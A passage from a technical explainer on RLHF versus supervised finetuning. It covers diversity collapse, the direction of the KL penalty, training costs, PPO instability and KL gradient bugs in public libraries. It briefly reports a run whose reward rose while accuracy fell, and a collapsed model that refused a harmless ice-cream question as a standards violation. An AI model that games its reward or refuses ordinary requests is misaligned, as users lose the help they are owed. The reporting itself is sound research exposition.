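The SFT model was the most certain on both tests, although it had learned only from human demonstrations. Its 16 epochs of training probably contributed. The results show that imitation can concentrate a model's probability more than reinforcement learning does, though the tests don't measure the variety of whole responses.

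### One style out of five

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF and SFT directly and found that RLHF generalised better to unfamiliar inputs but produced much less varied output.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prepared a model that could write database queries in five recognisable styles, then trained it with GRPO and the usual KL penalty. When they sampled 32 answers to each question, the starting model used all five styles, but after training, most answers were in a single style.

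Trying a question several times also helps less when the model's answers vary less. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the BIRD database questions using DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The share of questions it solved with its single most likely answer rose from 42.4% to 60.0%, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 75.0% to 69.0%. Training had made the model more reliable on some questions, but it no longer solved others that it used to solve occasionally.

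These results seem to conflict with the evidence that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point. But a model can stay fairly close and still lose most of its variety. The table returns to the question with three correct styles. One model has learned by reinforcement to answer almost always in style A. Another has learned by SFT from demonstrations divided equally between B and C:

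| | A | B | C | Wrong | KL(model, starting model) | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 59% |
| Correct answers kept in proportion | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 6% |
| SFT | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 2.16 | 52% |

The last column counts all wrong answers as one type. The model trained by reinforcement learning is much closer to the starting model than the SFT model is, but its answers are far less varied. It is also closer when KL is measured in the other direction, at 1.76 nats compared with 3.20 for the SFT model.

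Most of the 0.79 nats comes from removing the wrong answers, which any accurate model has to do. Collapsing onto style A adds only 0.10 nats, which reduces the reward by 0.002 points at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. The collapse has even less effect on an average over many tasks. If prompts like this one made up a tenth of the total and the model didn't change on the rest, the average KL would be 0.08 nats.

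Reinforcement learning tends to favour A even if every correct style earns the same reward. An exact gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes each response's logit by its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and the average reward is 0.5, A's logit rises by 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 and B's by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. A goes from 8 times as likely as B to 9.5 times as likely. The proof that reinforcement learning reaches the closest always-correct policy assumes an idealised procedure that preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers, but ordinary gradient steps change them.

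The narrowing can continue after a model stops making mistakes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a tiny language model to find routes through a network of 100 points. Its routes became less varied throughout training, even after it reached perfect accuracy on the training problems. Every correct route earned a reward of 1, so each one the model sampled became more likely. GRPO avoids this problem because its advantages are zero when every response in a group is correct.

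### Changing the direction of the penalty

Wang and colleagues found that a penalty on KL(policy, reference), the usual direction in RLHF, preserved some variety but reduced accuracy. Li and colleagues compared this direction with KL(reference, policy), which penalises a policy heavily for dropping answers that the reference model would give.

For the second version, they sampled answers from the starting model before training. When it solved a problem at least six times out of eight, they trained the policy to keep producing a correct answer from the starting model. On the harder problems, they used reinforcement learning with no penalty. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by Llama 3.1 8B after training on BIRD. Spider is another set of database questions, and the last column averages six mathematics tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem:

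| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No KL penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| KL(policy, reference) | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| KL(reference, policy) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On BIRD, both penalties preserved a little variety, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result. On unfamiliar tasks, the model lost more of its mathematical range with the usual penalty than with no penalty, while KL(reference, policy) preserved that range. These losses also show that reinforcement learning can cause more forgetting than single-attempt tests detect.

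The experiment changed both the direction of KL and the problems it applied to. The usual penalty applied to every problem, whereas KL(reference, policy) applied only to problems the model had already mastered. Some of the improvement could therefore come from not penalising the policy on harder problems. An earlier comparison on mathematical reasoning had favoured KL(policy, reference), so the best direction may depend on the task and on whether a developer cares more about the first answer or the range of answers.

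Li and colleagues also tested how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to keep its variety. As the penalty, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each of two distributions with their average. When they applied both the penalty and the reward to every problem, the model solved 76.6% of BIRD problems within 16 attempts, slightly more than the starting model. But its single-answer score was 57.4%, below the 60.0% it reached with no penalty.

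Training on the starting model's old answers works much like InstructGPT's use of pretraining text. Both use an ordinary supervised loss to train the model on material it would otherwise forget. Pretraining text covers a wide range of knowledge, while the old answers preserve ways of solving particular problems.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve with many attempts. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on mathematics without a penalty raised the average across seven tests from 65.4% to 68.0%, but the score on the hardest test, a 2025 competition, fell from 56.7% to 46.7%.

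A more recent method changes how the model divides its probability among good answers. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) sample a group of responses and give each a target share of probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward and α controls how strongly higher rewards count. If three responses have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and α is 1, their target shares are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The two correct responses get equal shares even if the model strongly prefers one, which works against the tendency to favour style A.

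They added this target to GRPO and trained models on problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. The average quality of the solutions rose from 40.1% to 43.9% of a strong solver's on written problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual ones. Scores on mathematics improved by about 2%. These gains are modest, and they don't show how many different solutions the models could still produce.

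## How costly and how fragile is each method?

Supervised finetuning usually needs less memory and computation than reinforcement learning, and its training runs fail less often. Its main expense is obtaining good examples. The differences depend on which version of each method a developer uses, and newer reinforcement learning algorithms have eliminated some of the extra memory and computation.

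### Memory

Training a parameter takes much more memory than using it. A common setup stores about 16 bytes for each parameter in training: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and the running averages that the optimiser uses. A frozen model needs only 2 bytes per parameter. If every model has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
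|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Language model | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Language model | Reference model | 126 GB |
| Best-of-n finetuning | Language model | Reward model | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model and KL penalty | Policy | Reference and reward models | 140 GB |
| PPO | Policy and value function | Reference and reward models | 252 GB |

These figures exclude the memory needed to process the text and to store any extra copy of the policy for fast sampling.

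The memory gap between PPO and SFT can be much smaller. OpenAI paired its 175B InstructGPT policy with a 6B reward model and a 6B value function, so by the same rule PPO needed about 3.3 terabytes, compared with 2.8 for SFT. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) avoided storing a separate reference model by training only small adapters, which are extra parameters attached to a frozen model, and switching them off whenever they needed the reference model's probabilities.

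### Computation

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10^15 operations per second for a day. For the 175B InstructGPT models, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days. Reinforcement learning with PPO-ptx took 60, which is 12 times as much as SFT but only 1.6% as much as pretraining. These figures are from 2022, and some developers now run reinforcement learning for weeks.

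Sampling takes up much of PPO's compute time. SFT can process all the tokens of an example at once, while PPO's policy has to generate its responses one token at a time. The reference model, reward model and value function then process each response.

Best-of-n finetuning also spends compute on sampling, and it trains on only a fraction of the samples. Mukobi and colleagues generated 16 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, about 33,000 in total, and trained on 2,048 of them. Their method, which they had not optimized for speed, took about six times as long to run as their version of PPO.

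### SuperHF and the difficulty of tuning PPO

SuperHF, the method Mukobi and colleagues proposed, is best-of-n finetuning with an update after every prompt and a penalty of β × KL(reference, policy).

The researchers compared SuperHF with PPO on LLaMA-7B. Although they started from TRL, a public library for training language models, and from settings that had worked in an earlier LLaMA project, they spent many months and hundreds of runs getting PPO to perform acceptably. When they varied the settings over 100 runs, 37% of the PPO runs diverged, meaning that the loss exploded, and only 15% raised the reward. With SuperHF, 85% raised the reward and none diverged in this way. Once the researchers had found good settings, though, PPO was about as consistent as SuperHF across 20 random seeds.

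They then kept their best PPO settings and varied only β:

| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

The smallest values of β gave the lowest rewards here, although in theory a smaller penalty allows a higher reward. Mukobi and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. LLaMA-7B averaged −2.73 on their test prompts without any finetuning, so the runs with β at 0.1 or below did not improve on the original model. The researchers had chosen the other settings with β at 0.2, which favours that value, and each score averages only 400 responses. A good β also depends on the scale of the reward, so these values don't carry over to other projects such as InstructGPT, which used 0.02.

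The comparison probably overstates how fragile PPO is. Its PPO runs used batches of 16 responses, while InstructGPT used 512, and Xu and colleagues got much better results from PPO with larger batches. Similar tuning problems may explain why Korbak and colleagues left their reinforcement learning runs out of their 2023 paper.

The evidence on quality is limited. GPT-4 ranked a SuperHF model first among eight models but preferred the matching PPO model in 55% of direct comparisons. The 640 comparisons were spread over 28 pairs of models, so each pair had only about 23.

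SuperHF could also collapse when trained without the KL penalty. One such model answered a question about how ice cream machines work by saying that the user had violated community standards, and it gave nearly the same reply to almost every provocative prompt.

### Problems with many moving parts

PPO creates additional problems because it involves several models that depend on one another. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different KL divergences. They also tried collecting human comparisons while the policy was training, so that the reward model could keep up with it. Their program retrained the reward model 19 times during a run and paused the policy's training whenever the labelers fell behind. This helped with summarisation, where labelers preferred the resulting policy about two thirds of the time over one trained against a fixed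 reward model.

A bug in any part of the system broke the whole run, and Ziegler and colleagues often had to switch to a fixed dataset to find it. By the time the labeling company identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches and training a new reward model after each batch.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes attempts to share parameters between the reward model and the policy, which would have saved computation. There were at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but 2 million sampled responses for the policy. Keeping the reward model accurate during that much policy training required repeated passes over the labels, which made it overfit. Reward models can also be unstable on their own, which is partly why OpenAI used a 6B reward model for InstructGPT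 instead of a 175B one.

Smaller choices also affect how well PPO works, and a developer could not work out these choices or their effects from the PPO formula. Practitioners have published long lists of such implementation details. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation that had no full stop in the right place. Mukobi and colleagues found that normalising the rewards helped, while clipping the KL penalty made no noticeable difference.

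### Estimating KL from samples

The KL penalty is another source of errors, several of which researchers identified only in 2025 and 2026. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate KL(policy, reference) from the responses that the policy samples. Let δ be a response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, analyse three common estimators:

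k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ × (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

Suppose again that only two responses are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true KL divergence is 0.37 nats.

| Estimator | If the policy samples A (90%) | If the policy samples B (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

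On average, the KL estimators k1 and k3 are exactly right and k2 is too low. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and has little noise when the policy is close to the reference model. If the reference model gives two options probabilities of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.0055 for k3 and 0.20 for k1. If the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, k3 loses this advantage, with a standard deviation of 0.67 compared with 0.66 for k1. Liu and colleagues point out that k3's variance can be infinite when the two distributions differ greatly.

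Some programs reduce the noise by clipping the logarithm. Tang, Chen and He (2026) explain in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that clipping introduces an error that more samples cannot remove. If we clip k1 to between −1 and 1 in the example, its average becomes 0.43 no matter how many responses the policy samples.

### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

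An accurate estimate of the KL divergence does not guarantee an accurate update, because the update also depends on how the program uses the estimate. InstructGPT subtracted the estimate from the reward and treated it as a fixed number, so reinforcement learning made heavily penalised responses less likely. GRPO instead adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates the estimate's formula directly.

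The second approach omits part of the gradient. Changing the policy changes both the penalty on each response and how often the policy produces that response, but automatic differentiation accounts only for the first effect because it treats the sampled responses as given. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this problem in TRL, in the Allen Institute's Open Instruct library and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

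The table shows how strongly each version pushes response A's logit back towards its reference value in the two-response example, calculated for the same β. It also shows what happened when Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained 7B and 8B models on mathematics problems in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025).

| Version | Average push towards the reference | Training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 0.20 | – |
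| k1 in the reward | 0.20 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.20 | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the reference model's probability drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the policy. The remaining gradient is noise that averages to zero, so the run has no effective KL penalty, whatever the value of β.

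The policy already gives B too little probability, and putting k3 in the reward makes B even rarer, because k3 penalises B by 2.39 and A by only 0.14. Shah and colleagues found that this version failed at every β they tried.

GRPO puts k3 in the loss. This pushes the policy towards the reference model, but it follows the gradient of KL(reference, policy), so the optimum is different. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, the RLHF target has probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. With a penalty on KL(reference, policy), the best policy has probabilities of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44, which makes the highest-scoring response about twice as likely for the same β.

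GRPO's version also weights responses unevenly. If the policy makes a response 20 times as likely as the reference model does, the correct gradient weights it by 3.0 and GRPO's by only 0.95. If the policy makes it 20 times less likely, the weights are −3.0 and −19. GRPO's penalty is therefore weak against a response the policy has learned to overuse, such as one that exploits the reward, and can cause very large updates when the policy samples a response it has made rare.

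In long responses, differentiating a separate penalty for each token causes a further error. An early token affects which tokens come later, and therefore the size of their penalties. Tang and Munos show that the usual loss omits this effect. PPO accounts for it by putting the penalty in the reward, because each token's advantage depends on all later rewards.

### How much the gradient errors matter

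Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward, the older method from InstructGPT, gave better models than k3 in the loss, which replaced it in many reasoning recipes. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher in relative terms with k1 on mathematics and 19% higher on college science, which it had not trained on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 16% and 4%. These experiments used checkable answers, so they don't show how much the errors matter with a learned reward model.

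The correct gradients also require the responses to come from the current policy, which is rarely quite true. Developers usually split a batch of responses over several updates, so the policy has changed by the later ones. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, add that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the policy calculate slightly different probabilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, work out how to weight each version of the penalty to get the exact gradient in these conditions.

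*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects DeepSeek's earlier formula by multiplying k3 by the response's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Differentiating this product restores the missing part of the gradient. DeepSeek also ignored badly scored responses if the policy had changed too much since producing them, which stabilised some runs. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* corrects the gradient differently, reporting k3's value but using k2's gradient.

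A correct penalty can make training more stable. Shah and colleagues tested asynchronous training, in which the policy keeps generating responses while updates continue, so training often uses responses from an outdated policy. Some of these runs were unstable without a KL penalty but stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

SFT on a fixed dataset doesn't have this problem. Its examples don't change with the model's probabilities, so differentiating the loss gives the right gradient.

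### RLOO, GRPO and public libraries

Two newer algorithms, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and GRPO, remove PPO's value function, which Yao and colleagues describe as expensive and noisy to train for language models. Both sample a group of responses to each prompt and compare their rewards. RLOO, which Shah and colleagues used, subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation.

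Suppose a policy answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −0.33. GRPO gives them 1.73 and −0.58. The proportions are the same, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes how much each question counts.

Removing the value function saves 112 GB of memory in the 7B example. With checkable answers and no KL penalty, a developer can also remove the reward and reference models, which reduces the basic memory requirement to that of SFT. In exchange, the developer has to generate more samples per prompt. Both algorithms also give every token in a response the same advantage, so a wrong step in a correct solution gets the same credit as the right ones.

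Other parts of the method have also become simpler. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that TRL has deleted the controller that adjusted β during training, and that most developers now use a small fixed β or, in many reasoning recipes, no KL penalty.

These changes reduce the resources reinforcement learning needs but don't necessarily make it reliable. GRPO still uses PPO's clipping, which Yao and colleagues consider poorly suited to large vocabularies. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio of new to old probability is 100, far outside the usual limits, although the policy has hardly changed. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which is within the limits, even though 19% of the total probability has moved to other tokens.

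*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes many failures from training models with checkable rewards on one or a few GPUs. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, a ranking based on 36 test examples changed when the test grew to 500. These are one practitioner's experiences, but they involve modern algorithms, and the rewards are much simpler than human preferences.

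Public libraries save developers from writing PPO or GRPO from scratch. They also spread mistakes, such as the KL errors in TRL and Open Instruct, which developers may not notice because a run with the wrong penalty can still raise the reward. SFT's advantage in ease of implementation is therefore smaller than it was in 2022, but SFT is probably still easier to implement correctly.

### The cost of good examples

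SFT needs demonstrations worth imitating, and these are expensive to get from experts. If each item took ten minutes, writing InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations would have taken about 2,100 hours, and ranking responses to 33,000 prompts would have taken another 5,500. RLHF needed both the demonstrations and the rankings, so it required more human work than SFT. But the reward model could then score 256,000 new responses without further labelling.

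Reusing comparisons as SFT examples is cheaper but can make a model worse. Mukobi and colleagues finetuned Alpaca-7B, a model already trained to follow instructions, on 8,192 responses that people had preferred in comparisons. GPT-4's rating of the relevance of its answers fell from 7.4 to 6.6 out of 10. The researchers thought most of the preferred responses were poor, just better than the alternatives. A developer would have to pay someone to find the good ones.

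InstructGPT had so few demonstrations for SFT that the model started overfitting after one pass through them. SFT on narrow data can also cause severe forgetting. Verma devotes a chapter to a bug that can silently ruin an SFT run. The bug is in masking, the step that selects which tokens the model learns from.

Developers often reduce the cost of examples by having a stronger model write them. Alpaca-7B learned from GPT-3.5's responses and was the only model in Mukobi and colleagues' comparison that improved significantly on general and safety benchmarks. A developer building the most capable model cannot rely on this method, because no stronger model exists to write the examples.
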